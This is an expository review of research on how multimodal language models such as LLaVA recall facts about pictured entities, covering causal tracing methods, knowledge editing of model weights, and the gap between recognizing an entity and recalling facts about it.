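# Causal tracing and knowledge editing for visual entities in multimodal language models

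## How a multimodal model answers a question about a pictured entity

A multimodal language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Papers call these models VLMs, LVLMs or MLLMs. People often ask them for facts that a photograph doesn't show, such as who designed a building or when an actor was born. The model must supply these facts from its own weights. Researchers have begun to trace where in the network this happens and to change single facts by rewriting the weights there.

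A user uploads a photograph of the Space Needle, an observation tower in Seattle, and asks, "Which city is this building located in?" This example comes from *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024). The tower is a visual entity, meaning a nameable thing (a person, landmark, logo or painting) that the question identifies only through the image. Basu and colleagues call the words that point to it, here "this building", the visual constraint.

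### From the photograph to the first word of the answer

Much of the research uses LLaVA, a family of openly available models with a simple design. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA-1.5, which uses a small network to connect a vision encoder to a text-only language model called Vicuna, the backbone. If the backbone learned that the Space Needle is in Seattle, it did so from text, before it was connected to images.

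The photograph first goes to the vision encoder. In LLaVA-1.5, this is a version of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) gives the variant as ViT-L/14 with an input size of 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder cuts the image into square patches 14 pixels wide, which makes 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total. It turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through 24 layers, in which patches exchange information, so the vector for a patch of sky can also reflect the tower beside it.

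These vectors do not yet fit the backbone, which expects vectors of the size it uses for words. In the first LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, a single matrix $W$ did the conversion:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ is the encoder's output and $H_v$ is the resulting visual tokens, the vectors that the language model takes as input alongside words. Liu and colleagues replaced the matrix with a two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5. Either way, each patch yields one visual token, so the photograph of the Space Needle becomes 576 tokens. The number varies by model; Basu and colleagues count 729 in a multimodal version of Phi-2. None of the 576 tokens is the word "Space" or "Needle"; the projection only ensures that each has the same length as a word vector.

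Meanwhile, the tokenizer splits the question into a dozen or so text tokens, and the backbone looks up a vector for each. The model then joins the two sequences, visual tokens first, and feeds them to the backbone as one input. As *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains, the visual tokens act as extra context, so the transformer needs no new parts.

The backbone of the smaller LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers, and each layer adds two things to the vector at every position. For position $i$ and layer $l$:

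$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term $a$ is the output of attention, which gathers information from other positions. The term $m$ is the output of the MLP layer, a small network that processes each position separately, using only the information already there. Therefore, only attention can move the tower's identity from the visual tokens to the question.

Attention is also causal, meaning that no position can attend to later ones. *What's in the Image?* (2024) points out that the question tokens can therefore attend to the visual tokens, but not the reverse. LLaVA places the image before the question, so the backbone computes the same thing at the 576 visual positions whether the user asks for the city or the architect. The computation that selects the city must happen later in the sequence.

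The model computes its answer from the last token of the prompt. It converts the last layer's vector at that position into a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and if it answers correctly, "Seattle", or the first fragment of it, gets the highest probability. The identity of the building and what the user wants to know about it must therefore both reach that position within the model's fixed number of layers.

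### Other ways of connecting images to a language model

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) divides multimodal models into three groups. In an adapter design, such as LLaVA, a small trained module converts the output of a vision encoder into tokens for an existing language model. In a cross-attention design, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, the language model instead has extra attention blocks that draw on the encoder's output during processing. A natively multimodal model learns from images and text together from the start of training, and the paper places Gemma 3 and GPT-4o in this group.

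*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) defines "native" by architecture rather than training history, so a model that injects image features into its middle layers by cross-attention counts as native. Training history matters more for studying factual recall, because an adapter model is built from a text-only language model. Researchers can test both models on the same fact, giving the adapter model a photograph of the Space Needle and the text-only model the words "Space Needle".

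LLaVA's backbone is close to Vicuna but has somewhat different weights, because training updates it. The first training stage uses image-caption pairs and changes only the connector, while the encoder and the backbone stay fixed. The second stage uses instructions about images and updates the backbone as well. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues used 558,000 examples in the first stage and 665,000 in the second.

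### Recognizing the entity and recalling the fact

To answer "Seattle" from what it knows, the model must recognize the building in the photograph as the Space Needle and then recall where the Space Needle is. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, call these steps identification and extraction. Venhoff and colleagues describe the task as a two-hop problem. If the question names the building, the model can skip the first step.

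A wrong answer can come from failing to recognize the pictured entity or from failing to recall the fact about it. A model that mistakes the Space Needle for Toronto's CN Tower may recall the CN Tower's location correctly and answer "Toronto". Another may recognize the Space Needle but fail to recall where it is. Cohen and colleagues also describe models that can do both steps but fail to combine them. Such a model correctly names the person in a photograph and correctly answers a question about that person when given the name, but gets the same question wrong when given only the photograph.

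Correct answers also need careful interpretation, because a model can guess "Seattle" from a skyline or a sign without recognizing the tower. Cohen and colleagues found cases of this kind, such as one where an athlete's French national team shirt suggests that he speaks French, even if the model doesn't recognize him.

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each step fails in four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They first tested recognition with yes/no questions, which a model passed if it accepted the entity's true name and rejected three false ones. When a model passed but answered the factual question wrongly, they asked again with the name in the question. They used PopVQA, a set of questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings built by Cohen and colleagues. The models failed the recognition test on 9 to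 23 percent of questions. On another 14 to 21 percent, they recognized the entity but produced the fact only once the question named it. In the largest group, about 37 percent of questions, they recognized the entity but got the fact wrong even when given the name.

*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes nearly the opposite. The study tested four newer models, with 9 to 30 billion parameters, that write out their reasoning before answering. Another language model then read the reasoning behind each wrong answer to determine which entity the answering model had identified. In 76.3 percent of the errors, it had identified the wrong one. Supplying the entity's name fixed 84.9 percent of those cases, or roughly 65 percent of all errors.

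Part of the disagreement comes from the test, because confirming a name is easier than producing it. A model can pass the yes/no check of Vo and colleagues on a tower it could never have named unprompted. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in their largest group the name did not help. The questions also differ. Vo and colleagues removed every item that any of their models could answer with a blank image, which excludes the facts that are easiest to guess. They also warn that their labels describe how a model behaves under their tests, not what went wrong inside it. There is probably no single figure for the share of errors that belongs to each step. Both steps fail often enough to matter, and anyone studying recall has to check recognition first.

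### How text-only models recall a fact

Researchers developed an account of the recall step in text-only models before anyone looked for it in multimodal ones. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treated a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). They gave the model a sentence that stopped just before the object, and it had to supply the next word.

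They used causal tracing, which damages the subject's name in the input and measures how much of the original answer's probability returns when the experimenter restores one internal state. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, the damage lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring states had a strong effect at the last token of the prompt in the late layers, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. It also had a strong effect at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. At this earlier site, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

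The position makes sense because attention is one-way, so the final token of "Space Needle" is the first place where the model has processed the complete name. Meng and colleagues proposed that the MLP layers there work like a lookup table, taking in a vector that represents the subject and outputting the subject's properties, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the sentence's last token.

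Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied the order in which information reaches the last token in GPT-2 and a larger, related model, GPT-J. They blocked attention from the last token to chosen positions, a few layers at a time, and measured how the answer's probability changed. Blocking the words that express the relation reduced the probability by 35 to 45 percent. Blocking the subject reduced it by up to 60 percent, and this effect peaked in later layers. Information about the relation therefore appears to reach the last token before information about the subject.

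Geva and colleagues then examined what information the model can collect from the subject's last token. They converted the vector at that token into vocabulary words and counted how many of the top 50 occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half; for "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Stark" and "Avenger". Switching off a run of early MLP layers cut the share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention in the same layers cut it by less than 30 percent. They call this process enrichment. The model adds many facts associated with the subject to the vector at that position, most of which aren't needed to answer the question.

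Attention layers select the answer from the information in the subject's vector. In 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 queries, some attention layer wrote an update to the prompt's last token whose top-ranked word was the final answer, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP layers. The right answer ranked only around 1,000th, on average, in the subject's own vector, so attention was not just copying the most prominent word there. On this account, when the subject is the Space Needle, early MLP layers add "Seattle" to the name's last token along with much other information about the tower. The prompt's last token comes to encode that the answer should be a location, and attention then copies "Seattle" to it from the name.

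Meng and colleagues locate the stored fact in the middle MLP layers, while Geva and colleagues emphasize lower ones. Geva and colleagues also found attention heads whose own weights link the subject to the answer in 30 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39 percent in GPT-J. If some of the knowledge is stored in attention weights, editing the MLP weights changes only part of it. Geva and colleagues' readings of early layers are approximate because converting an internal vector into words works less well far from the output.

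All of this evidence comes from text models, mostly from one family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing on 17 text models. GPT and LLaMA models showed the same early MLP site, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers at the subject's last token mattered more. Holding those attention layers in their damaged state barely reduced the effect, however, and only the harsher step of zeroing their output supported the finding. Still, Qwen models serve as backbones for multimodal models, so one cannot assume that the MLP account holds in a multimodal model, even for text-only input.

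The account depends on the last token of the entity's name, but the question "Which city is this building located in?" doesn't contain the name "Space Needle". The model instead receives 576 visual tokens, some of which cover the tower, and the words "this building", which would be the same for any other building. The text experiments cannot show whether the enrichment happens at the visual tokens, at "this building" after attention has brought the tower's identity there, or somewhere else.

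### Editing a fact

The location matters in practice for knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a particular fact while its other answers stay the same. For example, Meng and colleagues computed a small change to the weights of one MLP layer, designed to make GPT place the Space Needle in Paris. They chose a false fact so that the answer "Paris" could only have come from the edit. Such methods are called locate-then-edit because they first find the layers that carry a fact and then change the weights of those layers. Basu and colleagues extended the idea to multimodal models with a method called MultEdit, which they intend for correcting errors and adding facts too rare for the model to have learned in training.

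Suppose an editor changes the Space Needle's location to Paris using one photograph and one question, and the model now answers "Paris" when given that pair. The edit may have changed the model's stored information about the Space Needle, or only its response to that photograph and question. Generality tests in editing benchmarks vary the picture and the question to distinguish between these two outcomes.

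Two questions remain. The first is where the model retrieves "Seattle" when it is given a photograph of the tower instead of its name. The second is whether, after someone edits the weights there to change the answer to "Paris", the model also answers "Paris" when the user asks "Where would I have to travel to see this tower?" or uploads a picture of it taken at night from the other side.

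## Causal tracing with images, and the layers it points to

Causal tracing begins by damaging part of the input, which in a text model is the subject's name. For questions that refer to a picture, researchers have tried damaging the picture, the words that point to it, or both. This choice partly determines which layers seem to matter.

### Three runs and the indirect effect

The procedure of Meng and colleagues runs the model three times on one prompt. The clean run uses the ordinary prompt and saves the vector at every position and layer. The corrupted run damages the input just after the model converts it to vectors, so the model loses information it needs for the answer. The restored run keeps the damaged input but replaces the vector at one position and layer with its saved clean version, and the later layers compute as usual from there.

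If $o$ is the answer from the clean run, two differences summarize the result:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

The total effect is the probability lost through the damage. The indirect effect is the part of it that one restored state brings back. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Knowledge Storage and Transfer in Multimodal Language Models*, the slides for a talk on their study, illustrate the arithmetic with the Space Needle:

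| Run | Probability of "Seattle" | Indirect effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.92 | |
| Corrupted | 0.02 | |
| Restored at a layer that doesn't matter | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Restored at a layer that matters | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The damage lowers the probability by 0.90, and restoring the layer in the last row recovers 0.87, or about 97 percent of the loss. Several studies report this percentage instead of the raw difference because it can be compared across questions that start from different probabilities.

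The experimenter repeats the restored run for every token position in every layer and plots the effects as a heat map. With 576 visual tokens, about 20 text tokens and 32 layers, a single question requires about 19,000 runs. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report that causal tracing takes about 571 seconds per example, which they consider too slow to repeat for every fact an editor wants to change.

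Causal tracing can restore the whole vector at a position or only what one component added to it. The whole vector accumulates the outputs of all the layers so far, so restoring it is a strong intervention. Restoring an MLP output changes only one term in that sum, and when Meng and colleagues did this for single layers in GPT-2 XL, the effect was generally negligible. To make the effect easier to detect, they restored ten neighboring layers at once, from four below the plotted layer to five above it. Their strongest MLP result, plotted at layer 17, therefore covers layers 13 to 22, which makes it harder to attribute to a particular layer.

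The damage also has to be the right size. Meng and colleagues added random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, with a spread three times that of the model's word vectors. This lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0 to about 8.5 percent, averaged over ten noise samples per prompt. With noise a third as large, the probability fell so little that they could hardly measure a recovery. The heat maps looked much the same when they extended the noise to the word after the name.

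A high indirect effect means that restoring a state is sufficient to bring back the answer while the rest of the input stays damaged, but not that the model needs that state. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* that testing for necessity requires the reverse experiment, copying damaged states into a clean run. The two tests can disagree if the model holds the same information in two places. Across seven multimodal models, Bhutani and colleagues measured the range of layers in which restoring either the image positions alone or the text positions after them alone repairs the answer. A heat map that highlights one set of positions doesn't rule out the other.

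### Adding noise to the picture

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, built the first causal tracing tool for a model that takes images. They used BLIP, a small model with a different design from LLaVA. Its image encoder produces 577 vectors. A 12-layer question encoder processes the words and draws on these vectors by cross-attention, and a 12-layer decoder then produces a short answer. To corrupt a run, they multiplied all 577 vectors by random noise. They then restored single states in the question encoder and the decoder.

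Their test questions asked for the color of something in a photograph, such as a cow. They chose color because BLIP answered 80 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 26 percent for location and 3 percent for counting (partly because it writes numbers as digits). Averaged over 200 questions, only the last layer of the question encoder and the last three layers of the decoder had much effect.

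Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP may process words and image separately until the end, or that its last layers may override what the earlier ones contributed. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the noisy image vectors remain after a restoration, and later cross-attention can draw on them again and undo the repair. The strength of the noise was also hard to set. As they raised it, the average recovery generally fell, but it was negative at some settings, and they chose a middle value at which restoration was neither trivial nor impossible. The answer to a color question is visible in the photograph, so the experiment doesn't show where BLIP stores facts.

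### Replacing the picture with another one

Heavy noise gives the model an input unlike anything in its training, which may disturb its internal states in ways that have little to do with the missing information. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2024) avoids this by replacing the noisy image with a second photograph that differs from the clean one in one respect. The clean image might show a puppy lying on grass and the corrupt one a goat lying on grass, with a question that asks the model to choose between two animals. Other pairs differ in a facial expression or the state of an object. For the Space Needle, the corrupt image would be a photograph of another tower, and the question would stay the same.

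They also corrupted the text by replacing both answer options with wrong options of the same token length from another question. They applied the two methods to BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B, changing one kind of input at a time. Replacing the image highlighted MLP layers in the middle of the network, while replacing the text highlighted early and middle ones. Adding noise to the image highlighted only the last MLP layer, as Palit and colleagues had found. When Golovanevsky and colleagues used an image generator to make the second picture in each pair, the maps looked much like those from real pairs.

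They conclude that noise is unreliable for this purpose, partly because tracing with paired images points to the middle layers, as tracing in text models does. That argument assumes that the two kinds of model should agree. The match between real and generated pairs is better evidence, since it shows that the result doesn't depend on one dataset.

Causal tracing with noise also measures something different from causal tracing with a second picture. A second picture, such as a photograph of a goat, provides evidence for a wrong answer that the restored state has to overcome, while noise does not. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows this for object recognition. With paired images, restoring the states at the text positions did not override the image. With an image of pure noise, restoring the same positions across all layers fully recovered the original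 answer. The text positions therefore contain enough information to answer the question, even though the paired-image experiment suggests that they matter little for this task.

The results vary less between different kinds of noise. Bhutani and colleagues damaged photographs with blur, noise or low light, then restored all the image tokens at different layers. They found the layer beyond which this repaired fewer than half as many answers as restoring the tokens at the input. For a given model, this boundary moved by at most 1.44 layers between the three kinds of damage on one benchmark and 1.10 on another. *Where To Look?* (2026), which traces the vision encoder itself, found broadly similar results under two corruptions, though in LLaVA-NeXT the correlation between causal importance and image location changed from slightly positive to slightly negative. None of these comparisons tests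 factual recall, but they suggest that switching from noise to a meaningful alternative changes the results more than switching between kinds of noise.

### Changing the words and keeping the picture

Basu and colleagues were the first to trace factual questions about pictured entities in models of the LLaVA type. They first used the standard method, adding noise to all the visual tokens, after the projection into the backbone, and to the words of the visual constraint. No MLP or attention layers stood out on average across their questions about directors, places, brands and other entities, even when they restored ten layers at once. Their slides suggest a likely reason: a text experiment damages two to four tokens, whereas this one damages more than 576, so restoring the states at one position leaves nearly all of the damage in place.

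They therefore kept the image the same and changed the question. In the clean run, the model receives a photograph of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?" The corrupted run uses the same photograph but replaces "this building" with "Taj Mahal". The question still makes sense, but the model no longer needs the photograph to answer it, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. In another example, the photograph shows Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica. Replacing "this place" with "Paris city" lowered the probability of "Antarctica" from 0.86 to 0.003.

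The only inputs that differ between the two runs are the tokens of the constraint. Attention runs in one direction, so their influence spreads only to later positions:

| Position | Clean run | Corrupted run | Do the internal states differ? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 576 visual tokens | Space Needle | Space Needle | No, at no layer |
| Words before the constraint | "Which city is" | "Which city is" | No, at no layer |
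| Visual constraint | "this building" | "Taj Mahal" | Yes, from the input onward |
| Words after the constraint, including the last token | "located in?" | "located in?" | Yes, once attention has carried the change there |

Restoring a visual token therefore replaces a vector with an identical one, so the indirect effect is zero by construction. This method would miss any retrieval of facts about the tower that LLaVA performed at the visual tokens. It can only detect effects at the constraint and the words that follow.

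### The questions

For these experiments, Basu and colleagues assembled VQA-Constraints, a set of image-question pairs in which the constraint words are marked. The paper reports 9,700 questions, but the parts it lists add up to about 7,700. Around 5,000 come from the test set of OK-VQA, a benchmark of general knowledge questions about photographs. Another 1,500 pair a picture of a film director with the prompt "Name a movie directed by this director". The remaining 1,200 or so, called Multimodal Known, adapt the facts that Meng and colleagues used. Basu and colleagues replaced each subject's name with a phrase such as "this building" or "this newspaper", found a matching picture through Bing, and checked the downloaded pictures by hand.

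The team used GPT-4 to mark the constraints in the OK-VQA and Known questions, giving it 100 hand-marked examples for each set, and then corrected its errors. Another 650 questions have an added textual constraint, such as the year in "Name a movie directed by this director in 2006?"

Many of the OK-VQA questions, such as "What fruits come from these trees?" and "What sport can you use this for?", are about kinds of things rather than particular things with names. To answer them, a model must recognize a palm or a racket, which is easier than telling one tower from another. The evidence about visual entities comes mainly from the director questions and Multimodal Known, which together make up about a third of the listed questions.

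### The early layers

In LLaVA-7B, the strongest effects appeared at the visual constraint in MLP layers 1 to 4 in all three parts of the dataset. Restoring a single layer was often enough, but Basu and colleagues used a window of three for their main results because it gave more consistent maps. Early attention layers also had an effect, but a weaker one when restored one at a time.

For comparison, they traced LLaVA's backbone, Vicuna, on the original text versions of the Known facts. Significant effects appeared in MLP layers 4 to 7, but only with a window of at least five layers. They also traced a multimodal version of Phi-2, a smaller language model. Examples from that model showed the same early MLP pattern as LLaVA with a window of one layer, and its early attention layers also mattered.

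Basu and colleagues conclude that multimodal models retrieve facts from earlier layers than text models do, and that they use less of their stored knowledge to answer factual questions. The difference in depth is less certain than this suggests, because the two ranges are three layers apart and the text model's result needed a five-layer window, which blurs its location by more than the gap. Both sites are also early in a 32-layer network, and the slides describe them as "very early" and "early".

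The difference in window size is clearer, but it may come from the experiment rather than from where the models store facts. In the text model, replacing "Space Needle" with another name removes the tower from the prompt, so a restored state must supply the tower's identity or the fact itself to bring back "Seattle". In LLaVA, the photograph remains intact. Restoring a state at "this building" might only cancel the mention of the Taj Mahal and bring back the reference to the picture. Later layers could then use the visual tokens to produce "Seattle" as usual.

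That would explain why an early layer is enough, since early layers are where a model has only just processed the words. It would also fit the stronger recovery in LLaVA, for which the slides give a highest restored probability of 0.86, compared with 0.39 for the text model. This comparison is loose because the two models may have had different probabilities to begin with. The tracing results are consistent with both this explanation and the one Basu and colleagues prefer, in which the early MLP layers hold the fact. They support their reading by editing those layers with MultEdit, but later patching experiments by Venhoff and colleagues cast doubt on it for LLaVA.

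Questions with an added textual constraint gave a different pattern. At the position of that constraint ("2006" in the example), effects appeared in both early and middle layers, but only when Basu and colleagues restored at least six layers together. They infer that a question with two constraints draws on more of the model's stored knowledge. But the larger window may reflect what the corruption removes rather than the number of constraints. A year is written out in the prompt, like a subject's name in a text-only experiment, and replacing it removes the information completely. The text model needed a similar window of five layers.

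### From the picture to the last token

If the early layers at "this building" matter, information about the tower has to get there from the visual tokens. Tracing can't show this step, since the visual tokens are the same in both runs. Basu and colleagues instead measured attention contributions, which estimate how much one position writes to another. For layer $\ell$, the contribution from position $j$ to position $i$ is

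$$a_{ij}^{\ell} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} A_{ij}^{\ell,h}\,\bigl(x_j^{\ell-1} W_v^{\ell,h}\bigr)\,W_o^{\ell,h}$$

Here $x_j^{\ell-1}$ is the vector at position $j$ after the previous layer. An attention layer has $H$ parallel heads. Each head $h$ transforms the vector with two weight matrices, $W_v$ and $W_o$, and scales it by the attention weight $A_{ij}$, a number between 0 and 1. The sum over heads is the vector that position $j$ adds to position $i$, and its length measures the contribution. This is more informative than the attention weight alone, because a position can receive a high weight and still contribute a short vector.

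Contributions from the visual tokens to the last token of the constraint were largest in the first attention layer, just before the MLP layers identified by causal tracing. Within that layer, they came mostly from late visual tokens (540 to 576), and this pattern held in all three parts of the dataset.

It's odd that the positions are so consistent. If the tokens follow the usual reading order, numbers 540 to 576 cover the bottom row of patches and half of the row above it. In a photograph of a tower, those patches probably show pavement. Basu and colleagues hypothesize that these tokens summarize the image information relevant to the question. The tokens may well summarize the image, but that summary cannot depend on the question, because the question comes after them.

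These tokens are the closest to the question, so their contribution may be large simply because attention favors nearby positions. Golovanevsky and colleagues also found that a few uninformative patches receive extremely high attention from the text in both BLIP and LLaVA. Even a large contribution doesn't prove that the answer depends on it. A causal test would be to corrupt those 37 tokens and check whether the model still answers "Seattle".

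Bhutani and colleagues provide causal evidence for the related claim that a small number of tokens can carry most of what a model needs from an image. They ranked the vision encoder's tokens by their estimated effect on the answer, degraded the image, and then restored the tokens in that order. In four models, including LLaVA-1.5, restoring between 12 and 23 tokens recovered half as much as restoring all of them. Restoring tokens in random order took four to fifteen times as many to achieve the same recovery. However, the ranking was specific to each image and question, so the result does not support the idea that models rely on a fixed group of tokens at the bottom of the picture.

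The information must then travel from the constraint to the last token. In LLaVA, Basu and colleagues found that attention layers 16 and 17 contribute most to this transfer. This surprised them, because the contribution of the early MLP layers ends more than ten layers earlier. Text models show a similar delay.

These contributions were larger on average when LLaVA went on to answer correctly. Basu and colleagues tested whether their average over layers 16 and 17 could predict a correct answer on Multimodal Known. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. The attention measure scored 0.63, while the model's confidence, the probability it gave to its own answer, scored 0.76. The attention measure is available halfway through the network, before the model has computed an answer, but it would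 be poor at filtering out errors.

### Tracing objects instead of facts

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, returned to using noise and did find clear effects. They added noise to the photograph before it entered the vision encoder and left the question unchanged. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat on 500 photographs, asking questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" about objects that were present. The noise lowered the probability of "yes", and they measured how much of that loss each restoration recovered, as a share of the total.

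They restored a whole group of tokens at one layer, rather than one position at a time. The seven groups included the visual tokens covering the object, those before and after it, the word for the object in the question, and the last token. Restoring all the object's tokens together repairs much more of the damage than restoring one of 576 tokens, which may partly explain why noise worked here and failed for Basu and colleagues.

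Attention effects were strongest at the last token in the middle layers. Around layer 15, the last token's attention to the object's visual tokens and name also rose sharply. MLP effects appeared at the object's visual tokens in early layers, at its name in the question in middle layers, and at the last token in late layers. The effects of whole vectors shifted similarly, appearing at the visual tokens in layers 0–10 and at the last token from layer 18 on.

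The attention results agree well with those of Basu and colleagues, who placed the transfer to the last token in layers 16 and 17. The MLP results are harder to compare. Li and colleagues could detect early effects at the visual tokens because their noise changed those tokens, whereas the word replacement used by Basu and colleagues left them unchanged. The tasks also differ. The question about the dog names the object, so the model only has to check whether it is there, without working out which individual the picture shows or recalling anything about that individual.

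Gu and colleagues nonetheless cite the object results as evidence that causal effects in multimodal models are concentrated in middle to late layers, so they consider only the second half of the network when editing facts. That excludes the early layers that Basu and colleagues identified using factual questions. The object study cannot justify excluding them, because a model can confirm that a photograph contains a tower without retrieving the city where it stands.

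## The gap between seeing an entity and recalling facts about it

A multimodal model usually recalls fewer facts about an entity from its picture than from its name, even when it recognizes the entity in the picture. The size of this gap depends partly on how researchers exclude questions where the model did not recognize the entity or never learned the fact.

### Keeping only the questions a model should be able to answer

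In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) used the strictest filters. They collected pictures of everyday objects, foods and landmarks from three image classification datasets and had a text model write general knowledge questions about the entities, partly from Wikipedia. Each question has one version that names the entity, such as "In which city is the Gateway of India located?", and another that refers only to the image. A fourth dataset uses handwritten digits, where "5 + 17 =" becomes "the digit in the image + 17 =".

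They then filtered the questions separately for each model. The model had to name the entity in the picture, which showed that it recognized it, and answer correctly when given both the picture and the name, which showed that it had the fact. It also had to fail on the version without the name when the picture was uninformative, for example all black or random pixels, because a correct answer would mean it could guess from the wording. On average, about 790 image-question pairs remained for each combination of model and dataset.

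On these questions, seven models averaged 84.70 percent accuracy when the text named the entity and the picture was uninformative, but only 42.05 percent when they had the real picture and no name. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and versions of LLaVA. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer or the reference contained it. Requiring an exact match lowered the scores to 52.87 and 23.85 percent but left the ratio between them about the same.

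The second filter probably makes the gap look larger than it is. It keeps only questions that the model has already answered correctly with the name present, so it drops any that the model gets right from the picture but wrong from the name. This would produce some difference even if pictures and names worked equally well and the model's answers only varied with the prompt. The score with names gives a rough idea of this variation. It fell 15 points below the perfect score that the filter guarantees, just because noise replaced a picture that the model hardly needed. Variation of that size is far too small to explain a drop of 58 points.

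The average also mixes different kinds of tasks. The largest gap was for the digits, where accuracy fell from 98.66 to 31.28 percent. That task requires reading a digit and doing arithmetic with it, not recalling a fact about an entity. The drop is good evidence that models have trouble using what they recognize in a second step, but weaker evidence about factual recall. Of the other datasets, only the landmarks consist of visual entities, since baklava and beetles are kinds of things rather than individual things.

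### Detecting failures from internal states

Ashok and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal state at layer 20 of the Vicuna-7B version of LLaVA to flag the questions that the model would get wrong from the picture. The probe was right for 92.55 percent of the landmark questions and for up to 99.34 percent on the other three datasets. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for 52.80 percent of the landmark questions and 81.46 percent of the digit questions. On OK-VQA, whose questions had not gone through the same filters, the probe was right for only 64.32 percent, compared with 51.34 percent for guessing.

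The probe's high scores show that the model's internal states differ between right and wrong answers. But the filters had already removed the other reasons for failing, so the scores don't establish that the probe detects a failed link between picture and fact rather than wrong answers in general. Each question also appears with five pictures of the same entity, so if the training and test data shared questions, the probe could have partly learned which questions are hard.

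Vo and colleagues trained separate probes for the two distinctions that this experiment combines. One probe predicted whether a model that had recognized the entity would answer correctly. It scored 62.7 on a measure of precision and recall, compared with 29.6 for random guessing. A second probe, used only on wrong answers, predicted whether naming the entity would fix them. It scored 53.5, compared with 49.8 for random guessing. Vo and colleagues used different models and read their states before the answer began, so the comparison with this experiment is indirect. Still, it seems much easier to predict that a model will be wrong than to tell whether it lacks the fact or cannot recall it from the picture.

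### PopVQA

Cohen and colleagues built PopVQA to test recognition separately from factual recall. Of its 15,395 entity-image pairs, about 64 percent show celebrities, 18 percent landmarks, 15 percent paintings and 4 percent brand logos. Each entity has at least two questions made from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For example, "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" has a counterpart that asks for the spouse of the subject of the image.

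They first asked each model to name the pictured subject and kept only the entities it got right. This is a harder check than the yes/no questions of Vo and colleagues. Unlike Ashok and colleagues, they did not require the model to answer correctly when the question named the entity. A model can therefore do better with the picture than with the name, and its score with names reflects how much it knows about these entities.

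| Model | Entities recognized | Correct from picture (%) | Correct from name (%) | Drop (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 27.6 | 45.3 | 17.7 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | 844 | 21.6 | 37.8 | 16.3 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | 660 | 20.1 | 37.7 | 17.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 53.4 | 65.6 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 43.3 | 47.6 | 4.3 |

LLaVA-MORE uses Llama 3.1 as its backbone. Cohen and colleagues tested it with two vision encoders, CLIP and SigLIP. The drops are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

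Each row covers a different set of entities, and the sets for the smaller models are small. LLaVA-1.5-7B recognized only 6 percent of the entities in PopVQA, so its result describes only those it identifies most easily from images. Of the 925 entities it recognized, 343 were logos, which often contain the brand's name in writing, and 294 were celebrities, out of nearly 9,800 in the dataset. Its drop was larger for landmarks (22.2 points) than for logos (16.2 points), so reading names off logos does not account for the gap.

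Qwen2-VL's overall drop is small partly due to paintings, where it did much better with the picture than with the title (44.5 percent against 27.6), apparently because the picture helps it guess. Without the paintings, its overall drop would be about 7 points, and for celebrities alone it was 12.5 points. Cohen and colleagues credit the small overall drop to the model's newer training methods, which also update the vision encoder.

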